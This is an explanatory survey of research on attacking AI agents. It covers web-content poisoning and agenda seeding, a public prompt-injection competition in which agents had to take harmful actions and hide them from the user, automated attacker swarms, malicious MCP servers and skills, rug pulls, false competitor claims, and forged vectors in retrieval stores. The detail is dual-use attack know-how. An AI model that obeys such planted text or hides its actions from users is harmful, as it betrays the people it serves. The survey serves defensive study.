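Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 38% to 51% of reports cite the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. That range, from the last row of the table, is actually the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the page came up. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the edited page and 22% to 37% named the product.

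These rates assume that the added words appear in the search snippet, where they make up about a third of the text. A search engine chooses the snippet's text, so a real comment might not appear in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the attack on full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words at the end, where software that shortens pages is most likely to cut them. With three edited threads per topic, 18% to 31% of reports named the product. The attack can work without the snippet, but this version used ten times as much added text and more pages.

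The researchers' threat model gives the attacker only a search engine, but their simulated attack targeted pages chosen from records of what each agent had retrieved. An attacker could get the same records for an open system by running it, but a commercial product may show only the sources it cites. The results are also limited because all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and nobody tested how long such comments would survive moderation.

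Zhang and colleagues only counted how often OpenAI's and Google's deep research products cited user-written pages. They did not attack either product end to end, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's product. Google's product therefore looks more exposed, though a citation count can't show whether it would have repeated a planted recommendation.

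There is some evidence that people already attempt such attacks. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said they were being targeted and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports named a compound that does not exist.

Luo and colleagues conclude from WARP that editing one page that agents already retrieve works better than publishing many new ones. This is plausible, but the WARP experiments only added text to existing pages, so they don't show how well new pages would have worked. The obvious defence is to ignore sites that anyone can edit, but it's unclear how much this would harm the agent's output. On Co-STORM it lowered the average quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the score barely reflects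 the loss of first-hand experience.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

An attacker who emails an agent can usually get it to read the message, so the main uncertainty is whether the model will follow the instructions inside. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this step, a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

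Each of the 41 scenarios had one marked place for the participant's text in material the agent had already opened, such as the body of a marketing email or a comment in a code repository. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

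Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an overall rate of 3.2%. These rates count every attempt, including drafts that participants tried but never submitted for judging. The same successes would be 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The requirement to hide the action also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and kept it out of the final answer in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The more resistant models, including Claude Opus 4.5, took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. If the purchasing assistant sends money that the company can't recover, reporting the payment afterwards doesn't help much, so the rates for the action alone are the better guide to the risk.

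Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, which is too strong because the rates average over all participants. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the published average. The test did favor attackers, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to a company would have to guess both.

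### Low rates and repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about a 63% chance in two hundred. At the highest rate, 8.5%, eight attempts are enough for an even chance.

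Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and the attempts had been spread evenly, participants would have failed in about seven scenarios instead of 24. The attempts were spread unevenly because participants chose their own scenarios, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

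Suppose the 13 scenarios each had a success rate of 1.4% and the other 24 had a rate of zero, which gives the same 0.5% average. An attacker who cannot choose the target would then have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts at a random scenario, so the single figure of 39% is too high. That figure is too low for an attacker who knows which scenarios are vulnerable, because a hundred attempts at one of the 13 would have about a 76% chance of at least one success.

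Attackers also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. One group of nearly identical texts, which present the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who already has such a text has a much better chance of success than 0.5%.

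A content author can also make many attempts at once by putting one text where many companies' agents will read it. If those agents run on the same model, the attempts are likely to succeed or fail together. The expected number of victims is the same as with independent attempts, but a very large number is more likely.

### Newer models and automated attackers

The models in the competition date from 2025, and some newer ones resist its attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite Google's safety report for Gemini 4 and report that fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because that test reuses old attack texts, a low rate shows that a model resists known attacks, but new ones might still work.

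Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI agents write the new attack texts. For each scenario, eight teams of two agents searched for a text that would get the target model to make a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. After each try, the agents saw how close the text had come to working. They shared notes and could look up one another's best results. Each agent had 20 tries, so there were at most 320 per scenario.

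The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model withstood every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

| Target model | After 150 attempts | After the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

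The attacks thus succeeded against the strongest model in about a third of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is the share of single attempts that worked, while the swarm study counts a scenario as lost if any of 320 attempts works, so the gap doesn't show that the swarm study's strongest model is far weaker. Unlike the swarm study, the competition also required the agent to hide what it had done.

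The attacker's model made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. All of these attackers could write to the same place, so attackers who write content can become more dangerous when a better model becomes available, even if they can't write anywhere new.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless target actions. A model may refuse to delete a user's files because that is harmful, even if it would follow other instructions from a web page. Harmless actions test only whether the model follows instructions that don't come from the user. The results may therefore overstate how often the same models would do something dangerous, though Kurakin and colleagues point out that a series of harmless steps can together cause harm.

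The researchers also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a smaller test, they left those defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used GLM-5.3 as the attacker, which succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The attacking model, the scenarios and the number of tries allowed all differ from the main experiment, so the defences may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

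These automated attackers' biggest advantage over an ordinary content author is that they get feedback. An outsider who emails the purchasing assistant and has no copy of it to practise on may never learn whether it opened the message, let alone that it called the tool the attacker wanted but used the wrong account number.

### Injections on the public web

Experiments show what content authors could do, but not how often they try. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection and then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 instances. Of these, 12,075 came from a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, and the rest from targeted searches of two databases of internet-connected servers. Only the crawl can be used to estimate how common injections are. It found them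 on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instances of these instructions in the crawl data, people who supply content to a platform (such as job advertisements) wrote 17.6%, and ordinary users wrote 1.8%, in places like comments. These percentages count instances, not authors. One operator can put the same instruction on many pages, and the operators' instances came from only 179 hosts. Explicit instructions added to somebody else's page, the nearest equivalent to WARP, are rare in this sample. But the search would have missed WARP's recommendations, because they don't use the phrases that the researchers searched for.

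Many of the instructions were not meant to harm anyone's users. Khodayari and colleagues allowed an instance to have several aims, and these are the counts for some of them:

| Aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by asking for meaningless output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
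| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

The defensive cases are hard to classify. A website owner who tells AI systems not to summarise a page is protecting their own work, but an agent that complies is following the owner's wishes instead of those of the user who asked for the summary. The owner has the same control as a fraudster with a website, so a grade based on write channels can't show which of them is doing something wrong.

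About half of the instances were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text never reads these headers. The researchers classed 87% of all instances as invisible to human visitors, because of either their location or tricks such as tiny or low-contrast text.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text (8.0% for small models), 1.1% when they received the page's HTML, and 0.2% when they received the server's full response. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, which may be why models are more likely to treat it as ordinary content. However, models failed to produce a usable answer in 20% of the HTML runs and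 26% of the full-response runs because the input was too long. The low rates for those formats therefore partly reflect failed runs rather than resistance to the injections.

Explicit injections in the wild are rare, mostly crude and often ineffective. They also tend to last. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already had an injection in that copy. The counts are a lower limit because the search relied on known phrases and a general crawler, so it could not find disguised instructions, most non-English ones, or pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

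### Content that contains no instruction

A content author can influence an agent without giving it instructions. Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, which changes the standard an agent uses to compare products. The attacker invents a measure of quality and publishes three pages. One is a buying guide that agrees with mainstream opinion and never mentions the attacker's product, but says that the measure is important and that most reviews overlook it. The other two explain the measure in detail and rank the attacker's product first on it.

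The experiment used 20 product categories with invented brands, so the researchers could decide in advance which product was best, and the brands could not have appeared in any model's training data. The attacker's product was the third best of five. A research agent running on one of three models searched a closed collection of pages over three rounds and then named its top choice. The full experiment took 3,520 runs. Each percentage below is the share of 100 runs in which the agent ranked the attacker's product first.

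| What the attacker published | Many ordinary pages | Few ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Three pages praising the product | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages, each with an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Three agenda-seeding pages | 16% | 28% |

The praise failed because most other pages contradicted it, whereas none contradicted the invented measure because none mentioned it. The agent searched for the measure by name in 72% of the agenda-seeding runs with many ordinary pages and 88% of those with few, which led it to more of the attacker's material. Nearly every report mentioned the measure, but the models differed in how much weight they gave it. With few ordinary pages, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%.

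A detector that looks for instructions removed every page that contained one but had no effect on agenda seeding, which uses no instructions. Asking the agent to check claims against several independent sources worked better, cutting the rate from 20.0% to 8.8% for Qwen and DeepSeek together. However, without any attack, it also reduced the share of runs in which the agent picked the best product from 100% to 86.2%, mostly because the agent often declined to name a winner.

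The experiment doesn't establish that agenda seeding is generally stronger than prompt injection. The injection was a single fixed sentence, and the swarm study shows how much better an attacker can do by revising the text. Agents read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% to 100% of the attacked runs, but the collection had only 360 ordinary pages, so new pages were much easier to find than they would be on the open web. A real attacker would first have to get the pages ranked, a step WARP avoids by relying on somebody else's ranking.

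WARP also contains no instructions to the model, yet its simple recommendations did much better than the praise in this experiment. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues counted any report that named the product as a success, while Luo and colleagues required the product to rank first. Getting onto a list of suggestions is easier than beating a product that most sources prefer. The experiments also used different models, and GPT-4o-mini may be easier to persuade than the newer ones.

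Attacks without instructions are hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. If the measure were real and the product did lead on it, the same three pages would be marketing, and the agent would be right to consider them. Luo and colleagues could count successes because they had invented the products and knew which was best. With real vacuum cleaners, people may not agree on which is best, so an evaluator would have to check whether the agent's reasons were true instead of whether it reached the right conclusion.

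### Where benchmarks put the attacker's text

Many tests of prompt injection place the attacker's text directly in a tool result without specifying how it got there. For example, He et al. let both of their attackers put any text in any tool result at any step. It is unclear whether an attacker with that much control still counts as a content author.

What an attacker must control to alter a tool's result depends on who could write the altered part in a real deployment. Strangers write the product reviews that a shopping tool returns, so a stranger can put an injection in one. A booking confirmation normally comes from the company that runs the booking system. In the swarm study's main example, the injection is in the response to a request to book a tutoring session. An outsider could write there only if the confirmation repeated something they had supplied, such as a tutor's description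 of the lesson. Otherwise the attacker would have to control the booking tool.

| Experiment | Where the attacker's text goes | Who could write there in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The end of a snippet or forum thread that the agent retrieved | Anyone who can post on the page |
| Luo and colleagues | Three new web pages | Anyone |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One marked place, such as an email, a review or a repository file | Mostly outsiders, though some files may need editing rights |
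| Kurakin and colleagues | The response to the last tool call | The tool's operator, or an outsider whose words the tool repeats |
| He and colleagues | Any tool result at any step | The operators of all the tools |

The permissive tests are useful because, by the containment rule, a defence that completely stops an attacker who can rewrite every tool result also stops a content author whose text arrives in those results. These tests are also easier to build and repeat, and they examine the model without depending on a search engine's rankings.

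The argument works only for a defence that stops every attack. If a permissive test reports a 30% success rate, some of those successes may need a position that no outsider could reach, so real content authors could succeed much less often. Success rates from such tests also leave out the chance that the agent never fetches the text. In WARP, the agent didn't fetch it in 24% to 43% of runs, even though the researchers had picked the pages most likely to come up.

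The position and format of the text can also matter. A reference field may hold only a few dozen characters, and a comment appears among everything else on its page. The tests on real web pages also showed that models followed injections more often in plain text than in HTML. None of these studies tested the same text both where an outsider could write it and where only a tool's operator could, so the size of the difference is unknown.

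Dziemian and colleagues tried to choose places that an attacker could plausibly control, so their scenarios model a content author more closely. But they still gave participants the entire conversation and the exact action to aim for. An attacker can write in a realistic place and still know more than a real attacker would, so benchmark designers have to justify the text's location and the attacker's knowledge separately. For the purchasing assistant, a suitable test would let the attacker fill in the body of a quotation or a payment reference, within the real length limits, but not see the employee's request.

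## Attackers who publish the agent's tools and skills

A tool publisher is an attacker who supplies something the agent uses, such as an MCP server or a skill (a folder of written instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task). The publisher may be able to write the description that the model reads when choosing a tool, choose the results that the tool returns, or run code on the user's machine. Some publishers have all three powers and others only one, but researchers often use the term "malicious tool" for all of these cases. A defence that removes one power may leave the others in place.

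Suppose an employee finds a currency converter in a public registry and adds it to the company's purchasing assistant so the assistant can compare foreign quotes. The converter has no connection to the payment tool, and its publisher has never dealt with the company.

### Descriptions, results and code

Unlike a content author, the converter's publisher doesn't have to get the agent to fetch anything, because tool descriptions are normally in the context window from the start. The model is also meant to follow these descriptions, since it uses them to decide when and how to call a tool.

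The operator of a currency converter tool controls its results, and can return a false exchange rate or add instructions to a true one. A content author can sometimes write part of a tool's result, such as the reference on a bank transfer, but the converter's operator chooses the whole result and can give different users different answers. The operator also sees whatever the agent sends to the tool. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant-booking tool that asks for the user's health information on the pretext of preventing allergic reactions.

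An attacker's code can do harm without influencing the model. Where it runs depends on how the user connects the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains that the agent's software can either launch a server as a program on the same computer or contact one elsewhere over the web. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that many local servers inherit the agent's operating-system privileges, so they can read any file that the agent can. A malicious local server can start running its code as soon as the agent's software launches it, before the user has typed anything.

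A remote server's code runs on the publisher's own machine, where it normally has access only to what the agent sends it. A flaw in the connecting software can remove this protection. Errico and colleagues mention a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with over 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on the computer that connected to it.

| What the attacker has published | Description | Results | Code on the user's machine |
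|---|---|---|---|
| A registry listing that nobody has installed | Only for agents that read the registry | No | No |
| A remote MCP server that the user has connected | Yes | Yes | No, unless the connecting software has a flaw |
| A local MCP server that the user has installed | Yes | Yes | Yes, from launch |
| A skill that the user has installed | Yes, plus instructions for doing the task | Whatever its scripts output | Yes, if the agent runs its scripts |

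The powers can also belong to different people. A company that supplies exchange rates to an honest publisher's currency converter can falsify the results without changing the tool's description or code. Someone who writes a software library used inside the converter can change the converter's code but not its description.

Zhao and colleagues tested the powers separately. They built one malicious server for each of twelve kinds of attack. They ran most of the servers 15 times on each of up to ten pairings of a model with a host, the application that connects the model to its tools. Malicious code succeeded in every trial, whether it was in a tool or in the server's startup routine, because no host checked whether a server did what it claimed. The server with a poisoned tool description succeeded in 89.3% of trials. The server that returned malicious results also succeeded in every trial,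 but it only had to get the model to pass harmful content to the user, which is easier than getting it to make a payment.

The description attack depended heavily on the host. With GPT-4o, it always worked in a simple open-source host and never in the code editor Cursor. Using Cursor's system prompt in the open-source host cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 6.7%. Changing the prompt could not have stopped the startup code, which runs before the model reads anything.

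A more suitable defence is to limit what the code can reach. AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, runs each server in a sandbox and lets it use only the files and network addresses on a declared list. This would stop the converter from reading the company's contracts, but not from returning a false exchange rate or using its description to tell the assistant to include a contract in its next conversion request. The researchers treat attacks that change only the model's reasoning as out of scope.

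### Descriptions that redirect other tools

Because all the descriptions share one context window, a description from one server can include instructions for using a tool from another. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this a puppet attack in *Beyond the Protocol*. The attacker picks a trusted tool that many people have installed, then publishes a different server whose description includes a rule for using that tool, such as requiring every transfer to go through a certain address. When a user with both servers asks for a transfer, the model calls the trusted tool with the attacker's address, and the trusted server carries out the request because it is valid.

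Zhao and colleagues describe a version that collects data. The publisher writes a description that presents a tool as a security check, which must run after every other tool and receive that tool's output. If the model acts on this description, it sends the publisher the output of tools the publisher can't otherwise access.

The converter's publisher can therefore influence payments without controlling any part of the payment tool. Running each server in its own sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the instruction passes through the model and the payment tool stays within its permissions.

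Song and colleagues made 30 attempts at each of three attacks on five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Poisoned description of the tool in use | Description that redirects another tool | Honest tool that reads a poisoned outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 70% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 77% | 87% |
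| GPT-4o | 47% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 23% | 53% |
| Average | 64% | 52% | 81% |

In the last column, the tool's description and code are harmless, and the attacker's instructions are on a website that the tool consults. This attack has the highest average, although it is close to what a content author can do. Tool publishers could plant the same text in a tool's result, so the higher average doesn't mean that content authors are stronger. The three attacks also used different texts, and the experiment ensured that the tool would read the poisoned website, which a content author usually can't do.

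The models that were best at using tools were also the easiest to attack. Song and colleagues attribute Llama's low rates mostly to its limited skill with tools, but that doesn't explain why it refused 77% of redirection attempts. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern from MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and 353 real tools. Most of the 20 agent set-ups tested did badly, and the more capable models were often easier to exploit. This pattern may no longer hold. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, the strongest model resisted injections best, although those injections were in tool results, not tool descriptions.

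Han also cites a 2026 study with 9,720 test conditions. Resistance to poisoned descriptions varied mainly with the model, while nine agent frameworks scored within three percentage points of one another. This seems to conflict with the large effect of Cursor's system prompt. Perhaps the nine frameworks' prompts included equally little warning about untrustworthy tools. If so, the study shows only that the frameworks are similar, and the software around a model might still help.

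Han's own experiments used a tool that was described as summarizing the computer's status, but its code fetched commands from the attacker and ran them. Without a warning, the agent complied at least partly in 90.6% of runs. Adding a label with instructions to read the tool's code first, and not to call the tool if the agent couldn't read it, reduced this to 9.4%. The label suits local tools, whose code is on the same computer. It would also block legitimate tools on remote servers, because the agent can't read their code.

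### Descriptions that win selection

Large tool libraries don't fit in a context window, so the agent's software first retrieves a few tools whose descriptions resemble the request, and the model chooses among those. An attacker who wants the agent to use their tool has to write a description that gets the tool both retrieved and chosen.

ToolHijacker is a published attack that optimises a tool's description for this purpose. Its threat model is "no-box", which *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) explains as meaning that the attacker sees neither the model nor the tool library, including the descriptions of competing tools. A no-box attacker knows even less than a black-box attacker, and has to develop the attack on a substitute system, using their own retrieval software, their own model and guesses about what users will ask for.

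Assuming that the attacker can't see the competing tools is realistic for a company's private tool library but too restrictive for a public registry, where anyone can read every entry. Louck and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't see those tools can't make claims about them, so ToolHijacker's text praises only the attacker's own tool.

Attackers can also succeed with much simpler descriptions. Zhao and colleagues had five models choose between data sources offered by MCP servers, one of which came from the attacker and had a persuasive description. The models chose the attacker's source in 66.7% of trials on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose it, while OpenAI's o3 did so in 13.3% of trials and usually chose no source, giving doubts about their authenticity as the reason. A server's name may even be enough. In an example from the same researchers, a model mistook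 a server named "official-paypal-server" for the real one, which was named "paypal-mcp-server".

When an agent chooses an attacker's tool, it sends its request to that tool and reads the answer, so the attacker controls the results as well as the description. Honest publishers also want agents to choose their tools, so exaggerated descriptions don't always come from attackers.

### Servers that turn malicious later

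A publisher can wait until users trust a server before attacking. Song and colleagues describe a "rug pull," in which the publisher offers a harmless server, waits for people to install it, and then changes its description. This is easy when users start the server with a command that downloads the latest version each time, as the popular launchers npx and uvx can. A publisher can also change the server's code. The postmark-mcp package went through fifteen clean versions before an update began copying users' email to an outsider.

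Pinning the version of a local server prevents such updates, but the operator of a remote server can change it without the user downloading anything. A host can also compare each description with an approved copy. This works for remote servers too, but it only catches attacks that change the description.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied attackers who leave the description alone and change only the results. The server counts the agent's calls and returns honest results for the first N. If r is the honest result at step t, counted from zero, the server returns

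r when t < N, and A(r) when t ≥ N,

where A is whatever change the attacker makes. With N = 0, the server is malicious from the first call.

The benchmark has 360 tasks, such as looking up share prices or information about code repositories, and each run allows up to 15 tool calls. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted the tasks. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of the runs in which the agent called the tool after the switch and read a malicious result. This rate excludes runs that ended before that point, so an attacker who cannot make the agent call the tool often enough would succeed less often.

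The kind of change mattered much more than the choice of model. These are some of the averages across the six models, with and without SHIELD, a defence the researchers designed.

| What the server does after the switch | Without defence | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returns genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's shares | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses a value or an order, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
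| Alters values a little more with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |

By contrast, when the server tried to make the agent reveal secrets such as passwords in a single step, it succeeded in only 5% to 11% of runs, depending on the model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that training has taught models to resist suspicious commands but not to doubt the data their tools return. Similarly, content authors can get false claims past defences that look for instructions.

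They also argue that the honest phase makes the agent less suspicious, and say that agents refuse the same manipulation far more readily on the first call. But they report no results for N = 0, so the experiment doesn't test this. An agent with no other source of share prices can't recognise a false price on any call, so the attack may work equally well without the honest phase.

The delay more clearly helps the attack get past the people who vet the server. A tester who makes no more than N calls in a session sees only correct results, and nothing in the description reveals the attack. Reviewers could still find the counter in the code of a local server, but the code of a remote server isn't available to them.

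Waiting also helps the defender in one respect, because SHIELD can record what normal results look like during the honest phase and block later ones that differ. It couldn't do this if the server had been malicious from the start. SHIELD reduced the overall attack success rate to 42.7%, but it also blocked 7.7% of honest results, a rate that Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If false alarms were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one.

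### Malicious skills

A skill gives its publisher more influence over the model than a tool description does. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a coding agent reads a skill's short header at the start of a session. When a user's request matches the header, the agent loads the skill's instructions and runs the scripts they call for. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a filter can't treat their presence as a sign of attack. A skill that contains no code can still do harm by telling the agent which commands to run.

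MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills. The researchers generated 3,214 of them by having a model insert attacks into copies of benign skills, then ran each candidate with a coding agent in an isolated environment to check that the attack took effect. They kept 94.5% of the candidates with malicious code and 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. They also kept a skill if the agent recognised its malicious instructions and refused them, so these percentages are not attack success rates.

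Another 703 skills came from the public marketplace ClawHub, where real attackers had published them. Most were unsophisticated, and 86.3% contained instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, which was the actual malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection.

Only twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself instead of the computer. One changed a coding agent's settings so that every new session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. This gave the skill's publisher lasting access to the agent's startup process.

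### Counts from public registries

The 703 skills can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are, because Guo and colleagues collected them by starting from public reports of attacks and following the accounts involved. They cite two counts by security companies. Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about 1.9%. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills from one coordinated campaign on the same marketplace. The two counts may overlap, and only Snyk's includes a total from which to calculate a rate. Both count what attackers uploaded and give little indication of how many people installed it.

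Errico and colleagues list individual incidents involving MCP servers. They also cite a finding by the company Knostic that over 1,800 servers on the public internet had no authentication, which is a count of careless operators rather than malicious ones.

Attackers can easily get a server listed. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry only requires publishers to prove ownership of a GitHub repository or a web domain. Song and colleagues submitted a server to three other directories with documentation that openly described it as a simulated attack. All three accepted it, and one labelled it safe to use. Because the supposedly malicious function did nothing harmful, the test shows only that nobody acted on the documentation, and the directories might still have caught real malware.

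Song and colleagues also asked 20 people, most of them with experience in software or AI, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock directory. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, and 15 participants (75%) chose at least one of them. Participants chose about three servers on average, and three random picks would include a malicious server about 71% of the time, so the result suggests that people chose without regard to security, but not that they preferred the malicious servers. When the researchers told participants that four servers were malicious, only one person found all four and eight found none.

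Automated scanners also miss many malicious servers. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 of them, and mcp-scan, a popular scanner that concentrates on descriptions, detected four. Another scanner, which uses a language model to read the code, found all ten servers with malicious startup code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions.

The best skill scanner that Guo and colleagues tested found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. If 1.9% of a marketplace's skills were malicious, about one in thirteen of its warnings would be correct. Scanners' scores also depend on the sample. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, detected 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills but 21.6% of the full benchmark, because the real ones mostly delivered the kind of malware it looks for.

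### A publisher who lies about a competitor

All of these attacks involve something a careful reviewer could object to, such as hidden instructions, a false identity or malicious code. Louck and colleagues study a publisher who uses nothing of this kind, and instead makes a false statement about a competitor in the free text of a public catalogue entry. The publisher has a genuine account and can read every entry in the catalogue, but can write only the free text of their own.

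In the main example, a user asks a coding agent to add a software package for managing connections, and the agent finds two, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef has a release fourteen months newer than poolwarden's and 69 times as many downloads. According to poolwarden's description, it is connreef's maintained successor and development of connreef has stopped. This is untrue, but the agent believes it and chooses poolwarden.

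The researchers tested 30 pairs of packages, each with three strengths of evidence for the honest one, for a total of 90 cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 cases, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, chose it in 66. Without the false sentence, neither model chose it in any case. In a 72-case version where the model had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package 43 times and GPT-5.5 never did. Across thirteen further models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions.

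Checking where the text came from doesn't help, because it did come from the publisher. A valid digital signature on the package only reduced the attack's successes from 72 out of 72 cases to 69, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference. The strongest form of labelling reduced the success rate to 4.2%, but it disturbed more honest choices than deleting the false sentence did.

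Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing, meaning the right to make a given claim. Publishers may describe their own packages but may not declare someone else's discontinued. The check depends only on who wrote the sentence and which package it is about, not on whether the claim is true. The system deletes any sentence that makes a claim without standing, and the agent chooses again. The check flagged 0.9% of 645 natural pairs of catalogue entries. On the thirteen further models, the attack still succeeded in 10.3% of decisions after the sentences were deleted.

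The check is practical because it ignores whether a statement is true, but this means it also deletes true statements. Developers do abandon packages, and others take them over. If development of connreef really had stopped and poolwarden were its successor, the deleted sentence would have been the most useful one on the page. A registry could confirm successors itself, but someone would have to investigate the claims. The check also lets publishers lie about their own packages, so it doesn't stop ToolHijacker.

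This can be classified as a content attack before the agent installs the package and as a tool attack afterward. While the agent is reading the catalogue, the publisher is a content author who controls text that anyone with an account could have written, but no results or code. The method resembles agenda seeding, which also changes a choice without giving an instruction. Installing the package can make the attacker a tool publisher with the most dangerous of the three powers, the ability to run code on the user's machine. The experiments stopped at the installation call, so they measured how often the agent tried to install the package.

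The same sentence would be a tool attack from the start if it appeared in the description of a server the user had already connected. A stranger can't write there, because someone first has to approve the publisher. An agent that installs packages from a public registry on its own removes that step, so anyone with a registry account has a chance to run code on the user's machine. Requiring a person to approve each installation would restore it, but in Song and colleagues' study, people picked malicious servers about as often as they would have by chance.

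## Attackers who write to the retrieval store or the agent's memory

Researchers often use "poisoner" for anyone who plants false material in an agent's document index. Some can only submit a document and hope the agent finds it, while others can decide exactly what the model reads. How the index selects passages helps explain the difference.

### How a passage gets retrieved

The purchasing assistant's index may hold millions of passages, but the model reads only a few of them for each question. The lists of numbers that represent the meanings of passages and questions are called vectors, and an embedding model produces them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) write the score of a passage T for a question Q as

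S(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)).

Here f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and passages, which may be the same model. sim measures how similar two vectors are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software sorts the passages by score and adds the k highest to the context window. Combining this search with a language model is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

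To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to score higher than the legitimate passage ranked k-th, so even a low score can be enough if the store holds little on the subject.

### Contributors, direct writers and result controllers

A contributor is a content author who supplies a document that the company's software indexes in a store in the normal way. If the company automatically indexes its suppliers' contracts, every supplier is a contributor. Contributors choose the words, but the software computes the vector and records where the document came from.

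A direct writer can create, change or delete entries in the database, for example with a stolen administrator password. This attacker can store a vector that doesn't match its text. Suppose honest passages about bearing prices have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 with the assistant's question, and an instruction to change a bank account has a similarity of 0.2. The assistant won't retrieve the instruction if a contributor submits it, but a direct writer can save it with a copy of the question's vector, which raises its similarity to 1 and ranks it first.

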